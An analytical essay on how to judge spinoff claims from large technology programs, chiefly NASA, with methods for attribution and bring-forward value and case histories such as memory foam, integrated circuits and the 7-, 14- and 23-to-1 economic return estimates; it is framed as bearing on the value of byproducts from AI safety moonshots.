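# Spinoff claims from grand technology programs: the historical record and what it implies for AI safety moonshots

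## What a spinoff claim says and how to test it

A spinoff is a product, technique, tool or firm that came out of a large program and that people use for something other than the program's goal. Governments often point to spinoffs when critics ask what an expensive technology program was good for, and NASA, the American space agency, has published a yearly collection of them since 1976. Probably the best-known example, the non-stick coating Teflon, is wrongly credited to NASA. Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, discovered it in 1938, twenty years before NASA existed. *Space Urban Myths* (Cowing, 2005) reports that a member of Congress still credited the space program with it in December 2005.

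To argue that a program paid for itself through spinoffs is to claim that the technology came from the program, that it would not have appeared anyway, and that it was valuable enough to offset the program's cost. The first claim is false for Teflon. It is at least partly true for most of the examples NASA publishes today, so the dispute over those is about the other two claims.

The spinoff argument matters most when a program misses its main goal, because the byproducts are then all there is to show for the money. AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. An AI safety moonshot is a costly or long research program that aims to solve a central problem in that field outright but has a low chance of doing so, which makes it likely to end with only byproducts. A funder who knows the odds has to put some value on those byproducts.

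"Spillover" and "application" are close in meaning to "spinoff". A spillover is any benefit or harm to people who neither ran the program nor were paid by it. Spinoffs can cause spillovers, but so can a published paper or an engineer who changes jobs. An application is a use that the program intended from the start. In a chapter of Dick (2015), *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight*, the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge classes communications and weather satellites as applications, so their large benefits do not count as spinoffs of spaceflight.

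NASA has used the term more loosely. According to an older NASA Q&A page, a spinoff had to be a product on the market that incorporated the agency's technology or know-how. NASA's *Spinoff 2026* (2026) lists eight ways to qualify, including a successful business that a former employee started with expertise gained at the agency, and any product whose developers used NASA data. The agency has featured more than 2,400 technologies since 1976. Because the definition is so wide, inclusion in that count is weak evidence of how much NASA contributed to any one technology.

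### Five programs

The table lists the programs whose claims make up most of the historical record. The costs are in dollars or yen from different years, so they show rough scale but can't be compared directly.

| Program | Stated goal | Dates | Cost | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Apollo: land people on the Moon and bring them back. Space Shuttle: cheap, frequent flight to orbit | 1958 to today | Apollo $25.8 billion (about $309 billion in 2025 dollars); Shuttle over $192 billion in 2010 dollars | Apollo: nothing. Shuttle: its promised price and flight rate |
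| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Computers that reason from stored knowledge, using many processors at once | 1982 to 1992, with follow-on work to 1995 | About ¥54 billion | Commercial success |
| Strategic Computing (DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency) | Machine intelligence within ten years | 1983 to 1993 | About $1 billion | Machine intelligence |
| Strategic Defense Initiative (US) | A shield against nuclear missiles | 1983 to 1993 | Roughly $30 billion | The shield |
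| Fusion research (many countries) | Electricity from fusing light atomic nuclei | 1950s to today | No agreed total | A working power plant, so far |

NASA is an awkward fit for the table because Apollo reached the Moon. It is included because the agency and its supporters built the spinoff argument and its later programs fell short. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, the source of the Apollo figures, observes that Apollo got the money it needed when it needed it, but that most later NASA programs did not and slipped behind their original schedules.

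The Shuttle missed its targets by a wide margin. In the early 1970s NASA was talking about 48 flights a year at a marginal cost of about $15 million each, the policy scholar Roger Pielke recalled in Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011). The Shuttle flew about four times a year at an average of about $1.5 billion per flight. The two costs are not quite comparable, because the first is a marginal cost in 1970s dollars and the second is the whole program's cost, in 2010 dollars, divided by the 131 flights Pielke (2011) counted. The flight rates can be compared directly. Artemis, the current program to return astronauts to the Moon, had a landing date of 2024 when the White House sped it up in 2019. In October 2026 NASA was working toward 2028, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

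The Fifth Generation project missed its goal in a different way. Its engineers built what they had said they would build, but there was no market for it. The project's institute, ICOT, made logical inference the core of the design, and ICOT's *Aim of the Project* reports a finished prototype. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* describes five models of the machine, one with 512 processors. "Missed its goal" can therefore mean that the technology failed, that it came late and over budget, or that it worked and nobody bought it, and each of these outcomes leaves different things behind.

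### Six kinds of byproduct

Most people picture spinoffs as products. Memory foam, a real example, came from a NASA contract to improve the cushioning and crash protection of aircraft seats.

Techniques spread less visibly. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed digital image processing to enhance pictures of the Moon, and medical engineers later applied it to scans of the human body. A third kind of spinoff is shared facilities, such as launch sites, test chambers and tracking networks, which outsiders can use once a program has paid for them.

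Trained people carry what they learned to their next employer, which Bainbridge calls embodied diffusion. The Fifth Generation project employed around 100 young engineers (Ishikawa 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*), and any fair valuation of the project has to consider where they went afterwards.

A program can also supply early demand for a new technology, even one it didn't invent. It buys the technology while the price is too high for almost everyone else, which gives the makers income and practice. The standard example is integrated circuits, which were small and light enough to suit spacecraft.

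The sixth kind is a rival program abroad. Japan's announcement of the Fifth Generation project alarmed other governments, and the United States responded with Strategic Computing and Britain with the Alvey Programme of 1984 to 1990. Part of what those programs produced, and part of what they cost, should be counted as effects of the Japanese project.

Products leave sales records, while people and techniques leave very few records of any kind, and this skews the public argument. Bainbridge reads the social science that NASA funded in the 1960s and 1970s as showing that spinoffs in the narrow sense, finished inventions that moved intact to a new use, were a minor part of the benefit, and that the larger effect was to speed up progress across many fields. If he is right, a list of products can overstate NASA's part in every item on it and still leave out most of what the program contributed.

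### Testing a claim

Attribution is the question of how much of a technology came from the program and how much from earlier or parallel work. *Spinoff 2026* includes nitinol, a nickel-titanium alloy used in stents that returns to its original shape after bending. The US Naval Ordnance Laboratory discovered its properties in 1959. NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored extensive tests in the late 1960s and published a paper in 1972, and a Pennsylvania manufacturer based its products on that paper. NASA tells this history openly, and the entry is fair under NASA's definition of a spinoff. But a reader who credits the space program with the value of every nitinol stent is making a milder version of the Teflon mistake.

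Additionality is the part of a benefit that would not have occurred, or not as soon, without the program. Different people often make the same invention at about the same time, so without the program, someone else would usually have made the invention later. In that case, the program added bring-forward value, the benefit of having the technology some years earlier.

Suppose an invention is worth $100 million a year for ever, with the first year's benefit arriving a year from now. At a discount rate of 5%, its present value is $100 million ÷ 0.05, or $2 billion. Now suppose that without the program somebody else would have produced it three years later. The same stream of benefits, starting three years late, has a present value of $2 billion ÷ 1.05³, or about $1,728 million. The program added the difference, about $272 million. In general, for a yearly benefit B, a discount rate r and a delay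 of d years:

bring-forward value = (B ÷ r) × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^d)

If the program cost $1 billion, it appears to return $2 for every dollar spent when credited with the full $2 billion, but only 27 cents when credited with the bring-forward value. That value depends heavily on the delay. One year is worth about $95 million and ten years about $772 million. The discount rate matters much less. Lowering it to 2% raises the invention's total value to $5 billion, but the three years are still worth only $288 million, because the program still supplies only three years of benefits.

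This is close to the method of Mathematica's *Quantifying the Benefits to the National Economy from Secondary Applications* (1976), a NASA-contracted study. Mathematica asked technical experts outside the agency how much NASA had sped up each of four technologies, then used minimum, maximum and "probable" estimates in its calculations. The method's weakness is that nobody can observe the delay. Mathematica also assumed that other organizations would have done no extra research without NASA. Where a company would have stepped in, the true delay is shorter and the benefit smaller. But an analyst with a sound estimate of the delay has no reason to reduce the benefit again for shared credit, because the delay already reflects what everyone else was doing.

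The next step is to compare the benefit with a cost. Hertzfeld, in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, a review of NASA studies from the mid-1980s, lists four candidates: the cost of transferring the technology to industry, of the research project behind it, of a group of related projects, or of the whole agency. The choice can greatly change the ratio of benefit to cost. A reasonable argument for using the smallest figure is what Hertzfeld calls the "but for" rule. NASA would have developed the technology for its missions anyway, so the only extra expense was the transfer. That reasoning suits a decision about whether to keep a technology-transfer office, but it cannot justify the program, because it assumes the mission was worth its cost. For a program that missed its goal, the full cost is the right comparison.

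Analysts usually study the winners, as Hertzfeld complains, and Mathematica said it had picked cases where it expected large benefits. This selection does no harm if the winners' benefits, properly measured, exceed the cost of the entire program, because that cost includes the money spent on failures. It is a mistake, however, to divide the winners' benefits by the winners' costs alone, or to treat those benefits as typical of the rest of the program.

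It also matters who did the counting. *Spinoff 2026* relies on information from the companies that use the technology, who acknowledge that NASA contributed to it "wholly or in part". A company may well like having NASA's name attached to its product. Hertzfeld traces the economic studies of the 1970s to budget pressure after Apollo, when Congress and the White House budget office asked what more space spending would return. He writes that many of the analyses reflected how politically convenient a good answer would be. A sponsor's study can still be useful, but it matters whether someone without a stake in the result supplied the number it depends on.

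Harms come last in most accounts, if they appear at all. *Space shuttle's legacy* (Borenstein, 2011) notes the deaths of fourteen astronauts alongside the Shuttle's cost. Hertzfeld found that benefit studies also usually ignore side effects on outsiders, whether good or bad. A large program also hires scarce engineers away from other work, a harm that is almost invisible. Their wages pay for their time, but not for the lost spillovers from the work they would have done instead.

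### Four figures that answer different questions

Gross sales are the easiest number to find but a poor measure of benefit. If a firm sells $50 million of a product a year, most of that sum pays for materials and labor that could have made something else, and without the product its customers would have bought the next best thing. Mathematica instead counted cost savings and the extra value buyers place on a better product. For a type of insulation used to transport very cold liquefied gases, it counted the saving over the next best insulation. Sales can also understate benefit, since a technique that anyone may copy from a journal has no sales.

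An input-output estimate measures the sales and jobs that spending supports as it passes through suppliers. It shows which regions and industries have an economic interest in a program. It does not measure new technology, and the figure would be the same even if a program's rocket never flew.

A fiscal multiplier is the change in economic output for each dollar of government spending, whatever the dollar buys. It can account for private activity that the spending displaces, which a simple input-output estimate does not. Hertzfeld reports that the short-term multipliers for space spending are similar to those for other government spending, and notes that these effects last only while the spending continues.

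A social return is the yearly gain to the whole economy from research spending, expressed as a percentage of the amount spent. It is the only one of the four meant to measure the value of new knowledge. Suppose a program spends $1 billion on research, with a multiplier of 1.5 and a social return of 20%. The multiplier means that output is $1.5 billion higher, mostly around the time of the spending, and that total includes the government's own purchases. The social return means a gain of $200 million a year, which can continue long after the program has closed.

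Even a sound estimate of social return may not apply to the program in question. Most estimates are averages over many kinds of research, and NASA estimated in the 1980s that only about 9% of its budget went to basic research, with the rest going to development. The averages also cover past spending, while a decision to fund the next program depends on the return on the next dollar. Hertzfeld wrote that economists had not managed to isolate that return for space research.

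## NASA's product spinoffs, 1958 to today

The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958, which created NASA, required the agency to provide for the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information about its work. In the early 1960s NASA set up a technology utilization program, the ancestor of its present technology transfer office, to bring inventions to industry's attention. Its tools included the Tech Brief, a short notice describing a device or method that a company might use. In a chapter of the volume edited by Dick, the historian Andrew Butrica lists fifteen Tech Briefs on integrated-circuit technology that NASA's Electronics Research Center issued between 1967 and 1970, on subjects such as cutting silicon wafers and testing packages for leaks.

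Under the Space Act, inventions that contractors made with NASA's money belonged to the government unless the agency waived its rights. In NASA's reports to Congress for 1963 to 1969, Butrica found 27 waiver requests for circuit-related work. The agency granted 23, so most of these firms and universities could own what they had invented at public expense.

The annual *Spinoff* report, which began in 1976, publicizes NASA's spinoffs and also benefits the companies it features. Memory foam has appeared in at least six editions. Pacesetter Systems, which made heart pacemakers, appeared in the 1980, 1981, 1990 and 1996 editions. Bainbridge suggests that these stories gave the firm some added prestige with doctors and helped NASA's public relations.

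NASA's *Spinoff* has featured about 2,400 technologies in fifty years, or roughly 50 a year. *Giant Leaps in Innovation* (Bandari, 2019), a press release from the American Institute of Physics, gives a figure of nearly 2,000 new spinoff technologies a year. The larger figure is probably a count of inventions that NASA's staff and contractors reported, many of which never became products.

### Products that NASA only used

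NASA uses a web page about common myths to disown several of the inventions people most often credit to it. General Foods developed the powdered drink Tang in 1957 and had it in shops by 1959, three years before John Glenn tried it in orbit. Velcro is a Swiss invention of the 1940s that Apollo crews used to hold their equipment in place. Black & Decker unveiled the first cordless power tool in 1961, before a NASA contractor hired the company in the mid-1960s to design tools for astronauts. The agency also denies inventing barcodes, quartz clocks, smoke detectors and magnetic resonance imaging.

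In most of these cases, NASA was a customer or made its own version of an existing product, and the public mistook this famous user for the inventor. Bainbridge cites a 1980 Harris poll in Kentucky in which 48% of respondents believed Teflon came from the space program, and a third believed the same of synthetic rubber.

Some of the myths have a smaller true story behind them. NASA did not invent Teflon, but it developed a tough, nonflammable fabric of Teflon-coated glass fiber for the Apollo spacesuits. According to Bandari, the same material now covers 140 structures worldwide, including a football stadium in Qatar. Black & Decker's drill for taking samples of the Moon had to run on its own power source, and the work on saving power in its motor helped the company develop the Dustbuster, a cordless vacuum cleaner. NASA made a smoke detector with adjustable sensitivity for the Skylab space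 station. Honeywell sold it to the public for a time, but NASA reports that it is no longer available. These spinoffs are real, but they are worth far less than Teflon, cordless tools or smoke detectors as a whole.

### Memory foam and the camera-phone sensor

Memory foam passes the attribution test better than almost anything else on NASA's lists. In 1968 Charles Yost, an engineer with a NASA contractor, co-wrote a report on how people survive aircraft accidents. The report identified a problem with materials such as sponge and rubber, which spring back after an impact. It recommended a cushion that would fit bodies of different shapes and absorb a shock without immediately rebounding. Yost and Charles Kubokawa of NASA's Ames Research Center generally get the credit for the foam that met this description. Yost founded a company in 1969 to perfect it and sold the rights in 1974.

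The mattresses came much later. The original foam was unsuitable for ordinary bedding, and a Swedish company, Fagerdala World Foams, spent about a decade and millions of dollars developing a version that people could sleep on. Tempur-Pedic, which sells it in the United States, has told investors that NASA's engineers designed the foam to relieve astronauts of the forces of liftoff, but NASA's own accounts nearly always say that it was for aircraft seats. Bainbridge concludes that memory foam is a legitimate NASA spinoff, but that it came from the agency's aeronautics research. The best-known genuine spinoff is therefore weak evidence about what space programs produce.

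The image sensor in phone cameras has a closer link to space. In the early 1990s a team under Eric Fossum at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wanted to make spacecraft cameras that were smaller and used less power. The team made its sensors with CMOS, the standard process for manufacturing computer chips, and put an amplifier in every pixel. In 1995 Fossum co-founded Photobit to sell the technology.

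Others had worked on parts of the problem. Peter Noble, an engineer in Britain, described sensors with an amplifier in each pixel in 1968, but the chips of the time were too crude for good pictures. Around 1980 Nobukazu Teranishi and colleagues at NEC in Japan invented the type of light-sensitive element that most phone cameras now use. Fossum, Teranishi and two pioneers of the older sensor technology shared the 2017 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. The laboratory's contribution was large, but CMOS manufacturing was improving quickly and groups elsewhere were already making cameras with it. NASA probably brought the technology forward by some years, but phones would likely have had cameras eventually anyway.

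### Integrated circuits

The claim that Apollo created the chip industry is harder to judge, because NASA was a large early customer. A chip, or integrated circuit, combines transistors and the connections between them on one piece of silicon. Fairchild Semiconductor and Texas Instruments began making them in 1961, and NASA chose them for the computers that guided the Apollo spacecraft. Eldon Hall, who helped create those computers, wrote that the agency bought more than a million circuits between 1962 and 1967. The usual account is that NASA's orders raised production, which lowered the price and brought in ordinary buyers.

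Butrica could not confirm the one-million figure. *Aviation Week* reported in November 1964 that NASA had so far bought 200,000 circuits for the whole of Apollo, and an internal NASA report of 1965 put the number in the guidance computers at 150,000. By 1965 the Air Force's Minuteman II missile required more than 4,000 circuits a week, or over 200,000 a year. Nobody can say which customer was larger, because government statistics combined NASA and the military in a single category.

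Fairchild charged $120 for an integrated circuit in March 1961. The Apollo computer project paid it $31.10 each in May 1962 and $11.25 by October, though the price rose to $15 the following April. Commercial buyers held off because a circuit could cost 50 times as much as the separate parts it replaced. According to the historians Leslie Berlin and Christophe Lécuyer, the breakthrough came in the spring of 1964, when Fairchild began selling some circuits for less than those parts cost, and for less than it spent on making them. Within a year it received a single order for 500,000, equal to a fifth of the industry's output the year before. In 1966 the computer maker Burroughs ordered 20 million.

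Butrica reads this account as leaving no room for NASA's purchases to have affected the commercial market, which seems too strong. A company that sells below cost needs money and manufacturing experience from somewhere, and Herbert Kleiman argued in a 1966 dissertation that NASA's orders at higher prices helped Fairchild do this. Kleiman also thought that the use of circuits in a spacecraft, where a failure could end the mission, must have reassured hesitant engineers, though he admitted that this effect was impossible to measure. But Fairchild was already making a profit on transistors and had used the same pricing strategy to sell them, and the Air Force had reasons to buy circuits that didn't depend on the Moon program.

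Apollo therefore probably brought the commercial chip forward by a short time at most, but even that could be worth a great deal. At a discount rate of 5%, having a technology one month sooner is worth about 0.4% of all the benefits it will ever bring, and for integrated circuits those benefits are enormous. The historical record is not precise enough to show whether the delay without Apollo would have been zero, which would make the spinoff worth nothing, or a year, which could well make it worth more than the program cost.

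NASA also did research on how to manufacture circuits, mainly because it needed parts that would not fail. Its centers and contractors developed tests with x-rays and infrared radiation and helped turn the scanning electron microscope into a tool for checking quality on production lines. Butrica found little documentation of how far these methods spread to other users, so he looked instead at what happened after NASA closed its Electronics Research Center in 1970. In May 1971 a $5 circuit caused the loss of a Mariner spacecraft that had cost about $60 million. Faults in tests for Skylab then forced the agency to replace some 3,000 circuits for about $4 million. The timing suggests that the center had been useful to NASA, but it is not evidence that anyone outside the agency benefited, as a spinoff claim requires.

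A less famous purchase may be better evidence that NASA helped the chip industry. The first integrated circuits in space flew in November 1963 on the Interplanetary Monitoring Platform, a scientific satellite. For later satellites in the series, engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center chose metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistors, which hardly anyone was buying at the time. Nearly all processors and memory chips use this type today. General Micro Electronics, the first company to bring an MOS transistor to market, got its first MOS contract from this program. But IBM and Fairchild were already researching the same device, so here too NASA may have sped up the industry only a little.

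### Micromachines

NASA has gone further in its claims about microelectromechanical systems (MEMS). Manufacturers make these tiny sensors and moving parts with chip-industry methods for use in car airbags, ink-jet printers and phones. An agency publication described MEMS applications as "directly traceable" to miniature accelerometers that NASA developed in the 1970s to detect changes in speed. It put the industry's size at $3 billion a year.

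In a second chapter, Butrica starts the history much earlier. Charles Smith, a physicist visiting Bell Telephone Laboratories, published measurements in 1954 that suggested silicon could be used in pressure sensors, and companies were selling silicon pressure sensors by the early 1960s. In 1965 researchers at Westinghouse found a way to make a tiny suspended beam by etching away the layer beneath it, a technique that became basic to the field. IBM developed ink-jet nozzles in the 1970s.

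Lynn Roylance, a graduate student at Stanford University, developed the accelerometer and described it in her 1977 dissertation. It was one of the first of its kind and less than a tenth of the size of commercial devices with the same sensitivity. The idea came from talks with medical researchers, who wanted to measure the motion of the heart wall and to detect babies in distress during labor. A military research program paid for the early work, in 1973 and 1974. Roylance's professor, James Angell, mentioned the device to NASA in January 1974 "for informational purposes only", in a report on a different project that the agency was funding. NASA later funded Roylance through that project's grant.

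NASA also says that 83 patents refer to its original accelerometer work, the earliest of them in 1975. That date is hard to reconcile with a device that Roylance first described in print in November 1977. NASA can fairly claim to have helped pay for an important early MEMS device, but the evidence does not support tracing the industry to it.

### Eleven medical technologies

Many of NASA's most appealing spinoff stories are medical, and Bainbridge traced eleven of them through patents, company records and medical journals. He included all six health and medicine entries from the 1996 edition of *Spinoff*, so he did not choose those for their success or failure. Most of the other five came from late-1970s editions. The editor of *Spinoff* suggested the cochlear implant as an important example.

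| Technology | NASA's part | What became of it by about 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Bone stiffness analyzer (1996 edition) | Research with Stanford from 1977, later grants to a small firm | Worked, but x-ray and ultrasound methods stayed dominant |
| Balance-testing machines (1996) | Early grants, alongside the National Institutes of Health | On sale; maker's revenue of $5 million to $10 million in 2003 |
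| Anti-shock trousers (1996) | Adaptation of pilots' pressure suits | Off the market; doctors doubted that such trousers helped |
| Programmable pacemaker (1996) | Support for part of one company's design | In wide use, with many other contributors |
| Impedance cardiograph (1996) | Funding for the main research team from 1965 | Several makers; accuracy still in dispute |
| Telemedicine (1996) | Satellite trials in Alaska in the 1970s, part of the money for a Texas project | Growing, mostly over the internet |
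| Optacon reading aid for the blind | Some of the early funding | Helped thousands; production ended in 1996 |
| Nitinol dental wire | Published tests of the alloy | A commercial success |
| Memory foam | Funding and staff for the research behind it | A commercial success |
| Cochlear implant | An employee's patent of 1977 | Established treatment, largely through others' work |
| Neutron treatment for cancer | Use of an idle particle accelerator | Available at very few hospitals |

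The pacemaker shows how a small contribution can look like a large one. Doctors had a working pacemaker in 1952, and General Electric made one with two selectable speeds in 1961. *Spinoff* credited NASA with technology behind Pacesetter's more advanced model of the late 1970s. Robert Fischell, the engineer who links that model to the space program, attributed his pacemaker work to his experience on a Navy navigation satellite. NASA did pay for some later improvements, including a sensor to detect when the battery was full. The 1996 article accurately described a set of improvements by one company, but 62% of the Kentuckians in the 1980 poll regarded the rechargeable pacemaker as a result of the space program.

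Several teams worked in parallel on the cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve electrically. *Spinoff* credited it to Adam Kissiah, an engineer at NASA's Kennedy Space Center who was losing his hearing and studied the problem in the center's library during lunch breaks and evenings. But French researchers ran clinical experiments in 1957, and an American, Robin Michelson, received a patent for a simpler implant in 1973. Graeme Clark in Australia began work in 1967 and implanted a ten-channel device in a patient in 1978. A company that tried to develop Kissiah's design failed. His patent had some influence, since 45 later patents cite it, including one of Clark's. However, other teams were so far along that the implant would almost certainly have arrived at about the same time without it.

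The impedance cardiograph has a better claim to being a NASA spinoff. It estimates how much blood the heart is pumping from small changes in the chest's electrical resistance, without putting a tube into the patient. A team at the University of Minnesota filed for a patent on the basic instrument in 1964, a year before NASA began to support it. Turning resistance into a reliable measure of blood flow then took a long series of animal experiments, and team member Robert Patterson recalled NASA's support as vital. One manufacturer had sales of $30.4 million in 2006, but in 2004 the insurer CIGNA had refused to pay for the test because it considered the method unproven.

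Several of the other devices worked as their inventors intended but found few buyers. In the critical essay *NASA Technological Spinoff Fables*, Pike (1995) argues that this is normal. Engineers can build far more things than customers want, so a shortage of new technology seldom holds innovation back. The bone analyzer, for example, was quick, portable and cheap, but hospitals already had methods that were good enough.

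Bainbridge concludes that distinct inventions rarely arise wholly within the space program and then find uses elsewhere. More often, NASA improved something that already existed or funded one of several competing versions. He also came across no medical spinoff from space agencies' biological research in orbit. He remains sympathetic to NASA, and takes the eleven cases as support for the older view that its larger effect was on general progress.

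### What the products were worth

The most direct attempt to put a dollar value on the products was a 1989 NASA-funded study by the Chapman Research Group, which covered technologies from the 1978 to 1986 editions of *Spinoff*. It found about $21.6 billion in sales and savings across 259 cases. Only about $5 billion of this came from products, processes or companies that would not have existed without NASA's technology, including $1.6 billion from medical instruments. In the remaining cases, NASA's contribution ranged from small to large. Sales of commercial aircraft made up over $10 billion of that remainder.

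Pike compared the $5 billion with NASA's total budget for 1978 to 1986, about $54 billion, and arrived at a return of "ten cents on the dollar". Supporters of the agency were then quoting returns of $7 or more per dollar. Pike's calculation has some faults that overstate the return and others that understate it.

Pike's estimate overstates the return by counting sales as benefits. If a fifth of the $5 billion was a real gain over the next best product, the return falls to less than two cents on the dollar. The estimate also assumes that nobody else would ever have made these products, when in many cases somebody would have made them a few years later. On the other hand, it leaves out the $16 billion in sales to which NASA contributed in part.

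The periods of spending and benefit do not match either. A product in the 1978 edition usually came from work done years earlier, as memory foam did, so the $54 billion leaves out much of the relevant spending. This makes the return look too high. Much of what NASA spent in those nine years can only have produced benefits after the study ended, which makes the return look too low. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

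The ten-cent estimate is therefore unreliable, but it is fairly certain that these products repaid only a small part of the budget. Even if NASA received full credit for all $21.6 billion, the return would be only 40 cents per dollar. A later study for NASA also suggests a low return. Bandari reports that the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, estimated in 2013 that spinoffs return between $100 million and $1 billion a year to the American economy. NASA's budget that year was about $17 billion, which implies a return of between half a cent and six cents per dollar.

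Pike is less careful elsewhere. He claims that NASA's return was about 100 times worse than that of the commercial economy, which would require ordinary businesses to return $10 for every dollar. He puts a typical commercial return at 20% a year, which even if it continued for ever would be worth only $4 for every dollar, at a discount rate of 5%. He also praises NASA's aeronautics research for turning $2.5 billion into $10 billion of aircraft sales, but he counts those sales in full although they belong to the group in which NASA's share may have been small. Better aircraft were also the purpose of that research, which makes them an application, so nearly half of Chapman's total was not spinoff in the strict sense.

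### Evidence from patents

A patent study doesn't have to rely on companies to say what they owe to NASA. Ulrich Schmoch and colleagues presented one at an international astronautics congress in 1990. In the passage Pike quotes, they report that highly specialized space projects had a very low rate of spinoff. An invention very rarely came purely from space technology and spread to an unrelated field. Usually both the original work and its later uses served several purposes, inside and outside space. The researchers also traced many of the standard examples to the research boom of the 1960s.

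Bainbridge noticed the same concentration in the early years. His explanation is that NASA then had to develop space technology almost from scratch, in many areas at once, so the chances of finding something with wider uses were probably highest. If he is right, Apollo's record is a poor guide to what a mature program will yield.

Patent records also miss some contributions. Before the late 1970s, applicants often left out who had paid for their research, and a useful set of measurements may never lead to a patent. Nitinol illustrates the second problem. By January 2007, 6,154 American patents mentioned the alloy, and only 12 of them resulted directly from work for NASA. Another 102 referred to the agency's work, and most of those cited either its 1969 test results or the 1972 publication based on them. One was the patent for the dental wire. Its inventor, George Andreasen of the University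 of Iowa, had read about nitinol in 1968 and obtained a three-foot sample from the Navy. NASA's measurements were useful to inventors even though the agency invented neither the metal nor the wire.

Lists of products cannot measure the value of such contributions. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley have since looked for these contributions in data on American manufacturing.

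## The first estimates of NASA's economic return, 1971 to 1989

Before Kantor and Whalley, several research groups in the 1970s used statistics on American output and productivity to estimate NASA's economic contribution, most of them at the agency's request. Others added up the value of a few selected technologies, and Chapman extended this approach to 259 cases in 1989. The results ranged from no measurable effect to a return of 340 to 1. Three of the ratios, 7, 14 and 23 to 1, became slogans.

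### Midwest's 7 to 1

An economy can grow because it has more workers and machines, or because it gets more out of the ones it has. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow showed how to estimate the second kind of growth by subtraction. If output grows by 4% in a year, and extra labor and capital account for 2.5 percentage points of that, the remaining 1.5 points are the "residual", which economists often treat as a rough measure of technical progress.

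The Midwest Research Institute in Kansas City applied this method to NASA in 1971. As Hertzfeld describes it, the institute began with the residual for the whole United States. It subtracted the parts it could attribute to changes in the population, education, health, the length of the working week and economies of scale. It credited the rest to advances in knowledge, which it treated as the product of research and development (R&D). It then estimated how much the country had gained per dollar of past R&D, counting each dollar's effects for 18 years. Finally, it gave NASA a share of the gains proportional to its share of R&D spending.

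On this basis, the $29 billion that NASA spent between 1959 and 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987. That is a return of about 7 to 1, or 33% a year. The two figures are compatible because the $7 returned on each dollar is spread over as long as 18 years, averaging about 39 cents a year.

The problem is the final step, where Midwest assumed, without showing it, that NASA's research was as productive as other research. The national statistics would look the same if NASA's research had produced nothing and everyone else's had produced somewhat more than Midwest thought. The same method would have given any other agency or company a return of 7 to 1, whatever it had discovered. The figure is therefore an estimate of the return on American R&D in general.

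Midwest's estimate is shaky even as a national average. Midwest credited the whole remainder to R&D, which made the return look too high, because some improvements in productivity come from no formal research. The 18-year limit made the return look too low. Hertzfeld objects that knowledge does not expire, since later researchers build on it. *NASA's Economic Impact* (Cowing, 2010) reproduces a passage from the *National Journal* in which Midwest's own researchers admit to being "unable to fully measure the present and future economic impact" of what the country learned on the way to the Moon.

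### Chase's equation

Chase Econometric Associates, a forecasting firm under contract to NASA, tried to measure what Midwest had assumed. Evans (1976), in *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending*, also started from a residual, the yearly growth in the economy's capacity that extra labor and capital could not explain. But Evans entered NASA's R&D and everyone else's as separate causes. The preferred equation, fitted to the fifteen years from 1960 to 1974, was:

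technical progress (% a year) = −1.81 + 0.426 N + 0.074 R + 0.031 M − 0.157 C

N is NASA's R&D spending per $1,000 of gross national product (GNP), the country's total output. It is a weighted average of spending two to seven years earlier, because research takes time to affect industry. R is all other R&D, with the same delays and an adjustment for idle capacity. M measures the shift of output toward high-productivity industries, and C measures how fully the economy was using its capacity.

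The result depends on the 0.426. Average GNP over the period was $663.5 billion in 1958 prices, so an extra $1 billion for NASA would raise N by 1.51. Multiplying 1.51 by 0.426 gives 0.643, so the extra billion would eventually make the economy 0.643% more productive. That is worth $4.26 billion a year, and Evans assumed the gain would last forever. Evans allowed two years for higher productivity to affect prices and sales, so the gain started at $0.26 billion in the fifth year and reached its full size in the tenth. The 43% rate of return is the discount rate at which the present value of these gains equals the $1 billion spent.

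Other R&D earned only 21% in the same equation. Evans argued that NASA's discoveries spread more easily, because much military research was secret, companies kept their findings to themselves, and a good deal of what they called R&D was really marketing. This explanation is plausible, but the equation does not test it.

The evidence for the 0.426 is a single rise and fall in NASA's R&D, which went from 0.07% of GNP in 1961 to 0.58% in 1966 and 1967, then down to 0.17% by 1974. Productivity growth peaked in 1970 to 1972, about the expected time after the Apollo peak, and Evans thought the timing "much more than a coincidence". That may be right, but with only one peak to explain, anything else that raised productivity around 1971 would have fitted nearly as well, including a business recovery that the other variables failed to capture.

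Hertzfeld writes that Chase tried about 60 versions of the equation and chose the one that looked best, without documenting its reasons well. Evans describes the sixty as extra equations that Chase ran to test its preferred result. The preferred equation, which produced the headline figures, was favorable to NASA, with a coefficient of 0.426 against an average of about 0.32 across the sixty. Starting the data in 1956 instead of 1960 lowered the coefficient to 0.318, but Evans argued that NASA's spending before 1960 was too small for those years to be informative. Evans also made a choice that lowered the estimate, rejecting as unrealistic a one-year delay before research took effect, which would have produced a coefficient of 0.591.

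Evans also reported a "least favorable" version, with a coefficient of 0.231 and a return of 34%. Evans took the small drop from 43% as reassuring, but it understates how much the two versions differ. The lower coefficient is little more than half the preferred one, so each dollar of research produces little more than half as much extra output. The rate of return falls by only nine points because compound interest makes it insensitive to the size of gains that are five or more years away.

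### What the 14 and the 23 measured

Accounts of Chase's ratio differ. Hertzfeld reports 14 to 1, and 8.3 to 1 for a separate forecast, while Pike found supporters of the space program quoting $23 for every $1. Evans's tables show how all three figures come from the same study.

Evans's table of "pure" productivity effects ends with the result of NASA spending an extra $1 billion every year for ten years. GNP in the tenth year is $14 billion higher, because the gains from earlier years' spending accumulate. The yearly gains from a single extra $1 billion (0.26, 0.96, 1.90, 2.88, 3.74 and 4.26) also add up to $14 billion by the tenth year. Hertzfeld can therefore fairly call the figure a cumulative return of 14 to 1, even though it looks like a comparison of one year's output with ten years' spending, so long as the reader knows that it ignores discounting and stops after ten years. At a discount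 rate of 5%, the return falls to about 9 to 1.

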